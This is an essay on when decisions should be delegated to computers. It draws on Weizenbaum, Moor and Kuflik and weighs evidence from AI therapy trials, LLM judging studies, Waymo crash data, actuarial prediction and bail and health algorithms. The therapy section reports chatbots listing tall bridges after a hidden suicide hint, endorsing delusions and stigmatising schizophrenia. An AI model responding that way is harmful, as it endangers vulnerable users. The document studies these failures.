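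A patient with an infection mostly wants it to go away, though, and the doctor does not need to know what it feels like. Weizenbaum chose the judge and the psychiatrist because he thought their work was different. He also denied that the missing knowledge was information in Moor's sense, because he thought no description could supply all of it. Moor's examples show that outsiders can be competent at some decisions, which Weizenbaum never disputed.

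Moor's more damaging criticism was that Weizenbaum had never said what he meant by the "bases" of a decision. If he meant the computer's internal operation, it is unclear why that should matter, because people routinely judge one another competent without knowing how one another's brains work. If he meant the reasons a computer could offer, Moor thought it at least conceivable that they would be outstanding. A computer might support a judgment with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, or a diagnosis with an improved theory of mental illness. This may never happen, but Weizenbaum's argument does not show that it cannot.

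A defender of Weizenbaum could reply that "bases" has a third meaning. A judge who sends someone to prison could also be imprisoned and has some idea of what ten years of a life are worth. On this reading, the prisoner has a claim to be judged by someone to whom the reasons matter, and a computer that prints the same reasons cannot satisfy that claim. The reply saves the argument from Moor's dilemma, but it turns Weizenbaum's point into a claim about what people owe one another, which he would have to support with more than facts about how intelligence develops. The reply also casts doubt on some human decisions, such as those of a judge who signs a hundred orders in an afternoon without thinking about any of them.

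Moor himself thought people should test a computer's competence and then ask whether using it serves their values. Neither he nor Weizenbaum could test much in the 1970s, because programs could not yet hold a therapeutic conversation or write a judgment, as they can now.

### The psychiatrist

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known trial of a generative AI therapist, held at Dartmouth College, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with marked symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned 106 to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. They had trained Therabot on therapy dialogues they prepared for the purpose.

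Among participants with depression, average scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting group after four weeks, and by 7.9 and 4.2 points after eight weeks. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot. The effect on depression was large by the usual conventions for such trials.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people who receive any attention may improve more than people told to wait. The trial therefore cannot show that Therabot was as good as a human therapist. Unlike an unsupervised product, the trial also had staff who monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or the chatbot gave an improper answer, such as medical advice.

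Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, made the more demanding comparison with human therapists. She studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in war zones in Ukraine, half of whom used a chatbot while the others saw a therapist. Anxiety fell by about 30 to 35% with the chatbot and by 45 to 50% with the therapist. But many people in a war zone have no therapist, and the relevant alternative to a chatbot for them is often no treatment.

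Averages can also hide dangerous failures. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages like those a therapist might receive. One message mentioned losing a job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some chatbots listed the bridges, apparently missing the hint of suicide. The chatbots also tended to go along with delusions, and they showed more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression. Newer models may do better on these tests, since developers can train against known failures, but an office or clinic would need evidence about the version it planned to use.

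The bridge example fits Weizenbaum's claim that computers are alien to some human concerns. A later model that recognized the hint would weaken this evidence, but that wouldn't show that the model understood despair. The Therabot results count against the view that a machine cannot relieve suffering, but Weizenbaum's argument did not rely on that view. He had said that a treatment could relieve symptoms and still require too great a sacrifice.

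His fear about self-image is partly testable. Participants in the Dartmouth trial rated their bond and cooperation with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with human therapists. People who felt like mere objects would probably not have answered this way. However, the questionnaire did not measure how they saw themselves, and Weizenbaum might have found high ratings more alarming than low ones, since people's readiness to treat ELIZA as an empathic companion had disturbed him. To test his prediction, researchers would have to ask patients how they regard themselves and others after years of such therapy. A trial that compares treated patients with untreated ones could not test his wider claim about human culture, because the supposed harm would reach both groups.

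Some American states have restricted AI therapy without waiting for such evidence. Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, nobody may use AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may use it for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation. A Nevada law from the same year forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah instead regulates mental health chatbots, for example by requiring them to disclose that they are not human.

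Illinois's ban on AI therapy comes closest to Weizenbaum's position, because it depends on whether a person or a program provides the therapy and makes no exception for programs that perform well in trials. Legislators may have passed it for a reason like McCarthy's, that no product had yet proved safe enough. If so, good trials should eventually lead them to change the law, but not if they share Weizenbaum's reason. The ban also leaves a large gap, since people in Illinois can still discuss suicidal thoughts with a general-purpose chatbot.

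### The judge

A judge's work is harder to test than a therapist's, because there is often no agreed measure of a good judgment. Programs that predict whether a defendant released on bail will return to court are easier to test, because the question is narrower and the outcome can be checked. Researchers who study language models as judges have mostly given them cases that human judges had already decided in an experiment.

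In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal against a war crimes conviction that an earlier team had given to 31 American federal judges. Different versions of the case made the defendant more or less sympathetic and the lower court's decision more or less consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but precedent had little effect, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Changing the model's instructions did little to make it behave more like the judges.

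Someone who believes that judges should apply the law regardless of whom they like could conclude that the model judged better, while someone who agrees with Weizenbaum could take the same result as evidence that it missed something that matters to people. But law students in the earlier experiment behaved much like GPT-4o, even though they had human bodies and had grown up among people. The lack of a human life therefore cannot be the only explanation for ignoring sympathy. Legal training without experience as a judge seems to have a similar effect.

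Their later study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared a newer model, GPT-5, with 61 federal judges who had decided the same case in another experiment. The case was a dispute over a car accident, and the judge had to work out which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

The gap is impressive, but the setting favoured the model. The researchers had built the case so that the law pointed to one answer, which gave it a clear standard in Moor's sense. The judges had less than an hour and no law clerks. Real disputes more often depend on whether a witness is lying, or on what sentence a remorseful offender deserves. A model that applies a settled rule perfectly may be no help in deciding when to depart from it. Weizenbaum had also allowed that a computer's judicial decisions might be correct. He objected to the grounds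 for those decisions, and even a perfect score does not answer that objection.

Commercial services have begun to settle real disputes this way. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on documents. The system, developed using past construction awards, analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. In the earlier table's terms, it acts after approval. The developers of another service, Arbitrus, wanted the language model itself to be the arbitrator, and promoted the idea in the paper *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025).

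Customers of these services are willing to accept a computer's grounds for a decision. Weizenbaum argued that nobody should be, so their willingness does not refute him, but it does challenge him to explain what they are getting wrong. Two building firms that disagree over an invoice may want a quick, cheap and consistent answer, and neither needs the arbitrator to know what it is like to be human. They have also agreed to the procedure in advance. A defendant facing prison has made no such agreement and may need a judge who can understand remorse, so the firms' satisfaction would be poor evidence that a court could treat the defendant the same way.

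## Moor's test of competence and values

Moor's 1979 paper offers a way to treat the building firms and the defendant differently. He asked two questions about any decision people might delegate to a computer. First, how competent is the computer at making it, and how has anyone demonstrated this? Second, given people's basic goals and values, why is it better for a computer to decide than a person? A competent computer can still be the wrong choice, and a computer can be the right choice even if it decides slightly worse than a person would.

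### Competence as a matter of evidence

In 1979 Moor thought nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision. This put him at odds with both enthusiasts and sceptics. Simon and Newell had predicted in 1958 that computers would handle the full range of human problems "in the visible future", but Moor saw no strong evidence for it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely, because people grasp a situation as a whole and pick out what matters without conscious analysis. Moor agreed that people do this and that computers did it badly. But a process that looks lawless at one level can follow strict laws at another, so these skills might rest on steps that a computer could carry out.

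Logic sets some limits on computers. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop running. Moor pointed out that people seem to be limited in the same way, and that computers would probably do better than people if both tried. Whether to delegate a decision should depend on how the computer compares with the person who would otherwise make it.

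Competence can also be very narrow. DENDRAL, a program Lederberg and Buchanan worked on for identifying chemical structures, matched the best human experts on certain families of molecules but was no better than a novice in most of chemistry. A benefits office should therefore be wary of assuming that a program good at spotting undeclared income will also be good at judging a claimant's excuse for missing a deadline.

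Moor would judge a computer by its record where standards are clear and by its justifications where they are fuzzy. MYCIN's explanations let a physician check its advice about one patient without knowing its overall record. But experts who share a mistaken habit will approve of a program that has the same habit. Moor also thought it useful to examine the program itself, since a program with bugs can still produce good results. Samuel's checkers program had beaten a champion, but Moor said it would need a substantial record against a variety of opponents to establish its competence.

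Moor was equally concerned about people who accept a computer's competence too easily. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only worked out which 20% of the employees have the least seniority. The computer may be excellent at sorting a staff list, but that is no evidence that it can judge whether the company needs to cut jobs.

### Three rules that Moor rejected

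Moor considered three general rules about what computers should never decide. He thought each was initially plausible and gave a counterexample to each.

Moor argued against the rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. His counterexample was medicine. If a computer's diagnoses and treatments saved many lives, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people would have liked to decide themselves. Still, people enjoy making many of their own choices, and a computer that told someone which shoe to put on first would make life worse even if it chose competently.

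The strength of this counterexample depends on who wants to decide. A doctor who enjoys diagnosis has a weak claim to keep doing it if patients would die from the doctor's mistakes. A patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one has a much stronger claim to decide, because the choice depends on what he values, which a more accurate diagnosis cannot determine.

Another rule is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor replied that some work, such as certain factory jobs or prolonged space travel, is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be better to spare people from it and accept somewhat worse decisions. Arthur Kuflik also accepts less reliable computers for tedious work, but only if their mistakes would not seriously affect life or health. This condition matters in a benefits office, where automation could spare staff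 dull work while claimants suffered the extra errors.

The last rule, which Moor found the most reasonable of the three, is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. He asked readers to suppose that tens of thousands of people die in car accidents when people drive, that far fewer die when computers drive, and that the accident rate soars when people override the computer. He thought there would then be a persuasive argument for not letting people override it.

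In all three counterexamples, following the rule leads to much worse consequences than breaking it. Moor concluded that people should regard computer decisions instrumentally, asking in each situation whether delegation would better promote their values. Those values can include making a choice oneself. Kuflik gives the example of a computer that picks, orders and pays for a perfect birthday present for your mother. It may choose better than you would, but letting it choose misses much of the point of giving a present.

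### The ban on choosing values

Moor proposed one prohibition of his own, that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values should be, or the priorities among them. His examples of basic values included human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth and understanding. People judge all other decisions by these values and, by definition, have no more basic goals by which to judge the values themselves. A computer that could change them might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. Moor thought people would lose little from the ban, because basic values stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

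The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that people cannot keep the choice of values away from computers, because of what values are and how they are intertwined with computer decision making.

A driverless car illustrates the difficulty with Moor's ban, which covers priorities among values as well as the values themselves. As the car approaches a parked van on a residential street, it can slow down in case a child runs out from behind, which delays the passenger by a few seconds. However much it slows, it sets a priority between the child's safety and the passenger's time. Nearly every driving decision involves priorities like this one, because basic values conflict all the time even if they stay constant.

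Moor could reply that people set the priority and the car only applies it. That is a good reply if an engineer has written down how much weight to give each consideration, but it is less convincing if the program learned the weights from examples. Samuel's program also learned its weights, but its only aim was to win at checkers, so its results showed how well the weights worked. Driving has several aims, so someone has to decide how much delay to accept for a small reduction in injuries before anyone can say which weights are best. If nobody decides, the choice of training data will determine that trade-off unintentionally.

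Johnson's objection weakens Moor's reason for the ban less than it weakens his claim that the ban would sacrifice little. If the ban covers every trade-off that a program makes, it rules out many of the decisions he wanted to allow. He could relax the ban by requiring only that people can find out which trade-offs a program makes and change them. People would then still control the standards by which they judge computers. But even this version takes work, because a car company would have to measure how its cars behave near parked vans and ask someone outside the engineering team whether that behaviour is acceptable.

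### Deference and abdication

Kuflik (1999) considers when people can responsibly let a computer decide. Weckert (2007) reprints the paper directly after Moor's in *Computer Ethics*. Kuflik compares relying on a computer to relying on a doctor. A patient who follows a well-recommended doctor's advice has not given up responsibility for her own life, because she had good reasons to trust him. But she stays alert to obvious signs of trouble, such as the doctor being drunk or prescribing a bizarre treatment. If she kept obeying him despite such signs, she would be abdicating her responsibility.

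On this view, people can defer to a computer without checking every decision. They need to notice glaring failures when they happen and review the whole arrangement from time to time.

Kuflik applies this to an autopilot that flies more reliably than human pilots. A pilot who overrides it because he is bored, or thinks he can save 5% on fuel, is probably making a mistake. But if the plane is heading straight for a mountain, it would be absurd to do nothing just because the computer has a better record. The computer can be more reliable overall and still be less reliable in some situations that people can easily recognize. Kuflik therefore suggests an override that trained staff may use only in such situations.

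Suppose an autopilot with no override crashes on 10 of every million flights. Pilots with an override would save 4 of those, but would crash some planes that the autopilot would have landed safely. If they crash 1, the total falls from 10 to 7, and if they crash 6, it rises to 12. Limiting the override to obvious emergencies helps if it prevents most of the bad interventions while keeping most of the rescues. An airline can't work out how many flights pilots would save or crash just from knowing that the autopilot is safer than pilots on average.

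An override also needs someone willing to use it. Kuflik describes a 66-year-old patient in Texas who received a fatal overdose from a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25. The program had a fault that appeared when an operator corrected a command. When the patient cried out in pain, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik proposes having staff who would respond to the patient and shut down the machine, rather than giving the treatment by hand.

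Kuflik accepts that it may sometimes be wise to give up even the emergency override, but he thinks people can never responsibly give up the periodic reviews, which he calls background oversight.

He doubted that he and Moor disagreed, and he seems to be right. Moor argued only that it could sometimes be better to stop people from overriding a computer's individual decisions, and he also wrote that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent the computer is and what values it serves. For example, a city could forbid passengers to grab the wheel of a driverless taxi and still take the whole fleet off the road after a bad year.

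### The safety record of driverless taxis

Moor's car was imaginary in 1979, but Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020 and later expanded to other American cities. Comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers is close to the test of competence Moor had in mind.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Waymo's own research published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. It compares Waymo's rates for eleven types of crash with human benchmarks based on state mileage figures and police-reported crashes. According to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo*, the company has since reported on 170 million miles and claims 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 85% fewer involving cyclists and 81% fewer involving motorcycles.

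A company has an interest in such results, so an outside study is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. The study, a preprint submitted to a journal, covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a driver between 2021 and 2024, and about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas and years, excluding freeways.

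The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, including doubtful cases.

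| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| All crashes in Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| All crashes in Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| All crashes in San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| All crashes in Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, so it means very little. Waymo's advantage is much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, so the overall figure may not hold in the next city. The study also found too few crashes with cyclists to show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than human drivers at avoiding them.

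Driverless cars often travel empty, which explains some of Waymo's lower injury rate but not most of it. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside. A rough correction assumes that crashes of empty cars had hurt people as often as crashes of occupied ones, and counts every crash with unknown injuries as an injury crash for both Waymo and human drivers. With that correction, Waymo's rate is still about 66% lower.

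Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can outperform human drivers. That seems fair for Waymo's cars on the streets where they have operated. It is harder to say whether other companies' cars are as safe, because only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for a comparison. Both the company's research and the outside study rely on Waymo's own count of its miles.

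The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can drive better than the average and still drive worse than a careful person. The average is a sensible comparison for Moor's purposes if the taxis replace ordinary driving. If they mostly replace bus journeys, or add empty cars to the traffic, they could save fewer people than the crash rates suggest, or even none.

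Deaths are still too rare to compare. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, against 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 1.1 such involvements. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 170 million miles, the expected number is about 3.7, and such a fleet would still have had about an 11% chance of having at most one fatal crash.

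Average rates can also hide particular faults. In 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an inquiry into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone and caused minor injuries. CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, also mentions a string of recent recalls and federal scrutiny of specific incidents. Waymo's cars could have a fault around schools that barely affects their average over millions of miles, and investigators may find it, though one injured child does not show that the cars are worse than human drivers there.

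### What the record shows about overriding

Moor's argument against overriding computers depends on two suppositions, that computers drive more safely than people and that accidents soar when people override them. The crash data support the first for Waymo but do not test the second, because the study compares driverless cars with ordinary cars. To test the second, researchers would have to compare Waymo's cars with and without a person who can take over.

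Waymo runs some of its cars with a supervisor at the wheel, and 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes that the researchers thought serious enough to report happened during supervised driving. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless operation, so nobody outside the company can work out a crash rate for the supervised cars. Crash reports also leave out the times a supervisor took over and prevented a crash, so counting only the failures would make overriding look worse than it is.

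Even a very high accident rate when people take over from the car would not prove Moor's point, because people tend to take over when something already looks dangerous. Accidents would probably be more common on those occasions even if every intervention helped. The same problem arises when doctors or judges overrule a program's advice. A fair test would compare similar emergencies in which people did and did not intervene, or simulate what the car would have done if left alone.

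A "driverless" car can still have a person involved. Waymo uses remote assistance, but the federal crash data don't distinguish between a remote worker who steers the car and one who only gives it advice. Only someone who can steer or stop the car can override it in an emergency.

A crash involving Cruise, another driverless taxi company, shows why some power to intervene might be worth keeping. In 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. As with Kuflik's plane heading for the mountain, a person who saw it would know at once that the car should stop. A stop button for passengers or bystanders might have helped her, but people could also press it by mistake or as a prank and leave cars stranded in traffic. The crash rates don't measure how often a button would help or how often people would press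 it needlessly.

The case for background oversight is much clearer. Cruise stopped its driverless operations in October 2023, and the crash helped end its program. A regulator can also order a recall that corrects a fault in every car, without letting passengers take the wheel. But periodic review requires good records. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 overlapping federal reports to 977 incidents and then read the descriptions themselves, and they warn that this method will become impractical as fleets grow. They recommend that the government require every company to report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless from supervised operation.

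## Whether machines decide more accurately than people

Driving is a convenient test of a computer's competence because crashes are easy to count. Officials, judges and doctors often have to predict how a person will behave or work out what is wrong with them, and their mistakes can go unnoticed for years. Psychologists have compared people with formulas on such tasks for most of a century. The formulas usually do at least as well, but this finding is narrower than it seems.

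### Clinical and statistical prediction

In his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons of two ways to make predictions. In the clinical method, someone thinks over the information about a case, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a judgment. In the statistical method, a formula or table turns the information into a prediction by fixed steps. A clerk could follow those steps by hand, but a computer can apply them to thousands of cases in a second.

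Meehl, a psychotherapist, believed that therapists have some abilities almost nothing else could duplicate, because a therapist is an organism like the client. Weizenbaum later built his case on a similar idea. But Meehl did not expect these abilities to show in straightforward prediction, and the evidence supported him. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), about 20 studies existed by 1954, and the statistical method did at least as well as clinical judgment in every one.

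*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the standard later summary. It pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than people on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and people did substantially better in 6 to 16%. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate. Equal accuracy still helps the case for delegation, since a formula costs less to run than a panel of psychologists.

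Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview. This casts doubt on the assumption that a benefits office would make better predictions if its staff met every claimant, although interviews may have other purposes, such as letting claimants explain themselves.

### Why simple rules do so well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the formulas often predict more accurately than people even when statisticians haven't tuned them carefully.

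In one example, Dawes tried to predict the faculty's ratings of 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon from their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges. A formula with fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19, though he could check only 23 students for that comparison. When he put the three measures on a common scale and just added them up, the correlation was 0.48.

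The table gives the correlations for this example and four others that Dawes reports.

| Prediction | Judges | Formula copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
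| The same grades, with Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

For the second column of figures, researchers fitted a formula to the judges' own past judgments and then used it in the judges' place. Oddly, the formula was more accurate every time than the judges it copied. A person who sees the same file on two different days may give two different answers, because of tiredness or whatever case came before, while the formula gives the same answer both times.

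Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested whether the copies had captured some special skill in weighing the evidence. For each example, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each factor counted, so that higher grades always helped an applicant. On average, these did about as well as the copies. The judges' particular weights therefore added very little, and most of the gain came from applying some reasonable set of weights consistently.

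Simple arithmetic helps explain why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated measures on the same scale. One official ranks applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, so they disagree about which measure deserves double weight. The correlation between their scores is still (1·2 + 2·1) / (1² + 2²), or 0.80. Adding several weak clues also makes a stronger one. If m measures each correlate r with the outcome and c with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at

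m·r / √(m + m(m − 1)·c).

Three measures with r = 0.3 and c = 0.2 give 0.9 / √4.2, which is 0.44.

Fitted weights can make predictions less accurate when there are few past cases, because they pick up chance patterns in those cases. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 past cases per factor to beat equal weights on new cases.

Experts are still needed to know which factors matter and to recognize them. In one study Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. The doctors recorded the right features but combined them badly. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, while a formula that used the same features did predict survival.

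A formula also cannot use a fact that nobody has entered into it. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Such cases occur, but people give them more weight than they deserve. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, although neither Dawes nor the formula's inventor knew of any clinician who had done better.

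The correlations in the table are low, apart from the artificial task with ellipses. A dean told Dawes that the formula's correlation of 0.4 with faculty ratings was little better than the committee's 0.2, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone believed the other 84% was predictable. Both men had a point. A university that must fill every place benefits from the better ranking. But an office deciding whether to cut off a claimant's money doesn't have to cut off anybody, so a formula that beats its staff still isn't good enough if it is usually wrong about the people it flags.

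### The bail study

The best-known modern comparison concerns American judges who decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the study's main results use "crime" to mean missed court appearances.

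Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had no outcome to check when the program would have released someone whom a judge jailed. They could not assume that this person would have behaved like a released defendant with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something alarming that was not in the file.

The study got around part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 75. The court assigns cases roughly at random, so both groups see similar defendants. The program can "jail" the 10 it considers riskiest among the 85 whom the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. The researchers then compare the remaining 75 with the 75 whom the strict judges released. They never have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If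 the strict judges had picked the extra defendants to jail this way, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many extra defendants. Alternatively, they could have jailed the same number and achieved a 75.8% larger reduction in crime.

This method can only add people to the jail. To estimate what would happen if the program ranked every defendant afresh, the researchers had to make assumptions about those whom judges had jailed, and they reported a range:

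| Policy | If jailed defendants were all certain to offend | If jailed defendants resembled similar released ones |
|---|---|---|
| Same number jailed, change in crime | 14.4% lower | 24.7% lower |
| Same crime, change in number jailed | 18.5% lower | 41.9% lower |

The pessimistic column is the more impressive one because the program ranked people better than the judges did, even assuming that everyone the judges jailed would have offended if released.

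Much of the judges' error involved the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1% whom the program rated most risky, and more than half of those released failed to return to court. Like Dawes, the researchers also built a formula that copied the human decisions, and again the copy outperformed the people. What the judges observed in the courtroom seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

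Judges may care about more than missed appearances. The researchers checked the most obvious alternatives and found that the program could also have lowered arrests for violent crime while jailing fewer black and Hispanic defendants. They could not check every consideration, such as whether a defendant had a child at home. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, later analysed 758,027 New York decisions with a test meant to allow for judges' differing priorities. He found the decisions of at least 32% of the judges "inconsistent with expected utility maximization", as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports. Roughly, this means that if these judges' beliefs about risk were accurate, no consistent view of how bad each kind of mistake is could explain their decisions. The test did not show such mistakes by the other judges, so the case for replacing them is weaker.

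The bail study is a simulation. It shows how well a program could have ranked past defendants, but New York's judges would have been free to ignore the ranking, and doing so could have raised or lowered the gain.

### COMPAS and untrained people

The promising results for the bail program do not extend to every program that courts buy. COMPAS, a commercial tool, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants, according to *Psychological AI*. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared it with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice.

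Researchers recruited workers online and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, with their age, sex, charge and previous record. The workers guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Individual workers were right about 62% of the time. Taking the majority view of 20 workers for each defendant raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65% for the risk-assessment software COMPAS. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions also reached about 67%, although COMPAS has 137 features available to it. About 45% of the defendants in the data did reoffend, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time.

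This result fits quite well with what Dawes found, though it is often taken as evidence against formulas in general. The workers read descriptions already reduced to the factors that matter, and combining 20 opinions removes much of the inconsistency that makes individual judgments less accurate. The study mainly challenged the idea that a secret and complicated product must predict better than a simple rule. A court that pays for COMPAS may learn nothing it could not work out from a defendant's age and record.

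Unlike judges, the workers were also told after each guess whether it was right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment and got much the same result. But when they removed the immediate feedback, or gave people longer case files of the kind judges see, the algorithms did better than the people. People had learned from the feedback roughly how common reoffending was, and without it they predicted reoffending too often when it was rare.

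Newer programs may do better than COMPAS. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) reports models that outperform existing tools on a national database of convicted offenders, and suggests that British police could consider using them to prevent crimes. It also describes nearly a century of attempts to forecast reoffending as a mixed success. Outperforming the existing tools is a modest achievement if they are no better than a two-factor formula, and even a good forecast can prevent crimes only if the police can do something useful with it.

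### How far anyone can predict a life

The Fragile Families Challenge directly tested Dawes's question about the other 84%. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organizers used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American children from birth, with nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each family up to the child's ninth year. They asked researchers to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: school grades, the child's perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or received job training. They kept some of the answers secret, and 160 teams sent in predictions.

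Each entry was scored so that 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used elaborate machine learning methods, but these barely improved on an ordinary regression with four factors that a specialist had picked, including the mother's education and marital status.

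A sample of 4,000 is small for machine learning, and six years is a long time in a child's life, so the result does not rule out better predictions from larger datasets over shorter periods. But some events that shape a child's life happen after the data is collected. For example, a death in the family after the last survey can cause a teenager's grades to fall. Lundberg and other researchers later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) and concluded that people should expect this sort of unpredictability even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

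People are unlikely to do better than the programs here. The challenge weakens the case for basing serious decisions on long-range predictions, whether people or programs make them. An office that wants to help families who may face eviction might do more good by offering help when they first miss rent than by scoring their children at age nine.

### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

A program can also predict very well and still fail the people it serves if its designers chose the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of this in American health care.

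Hospitals used a commercial program to find patients with complex needs who could be offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program scored patients by their predicted medical costs, and those above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates. Cost seemed a sensible proxy for need because sick people generally cost more and every dollar is recorded.

The data covered about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, so the program was predicting cost as intended. But the black patients were considerably sicker, with 26% more chronic illnesses at the threshold for automatic referral. The health system had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white ones, partly because black patients had more trouble getting care, and the program had learned to predict the same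 pattern. If the hospital had instead given the places to the sickest patients, the black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

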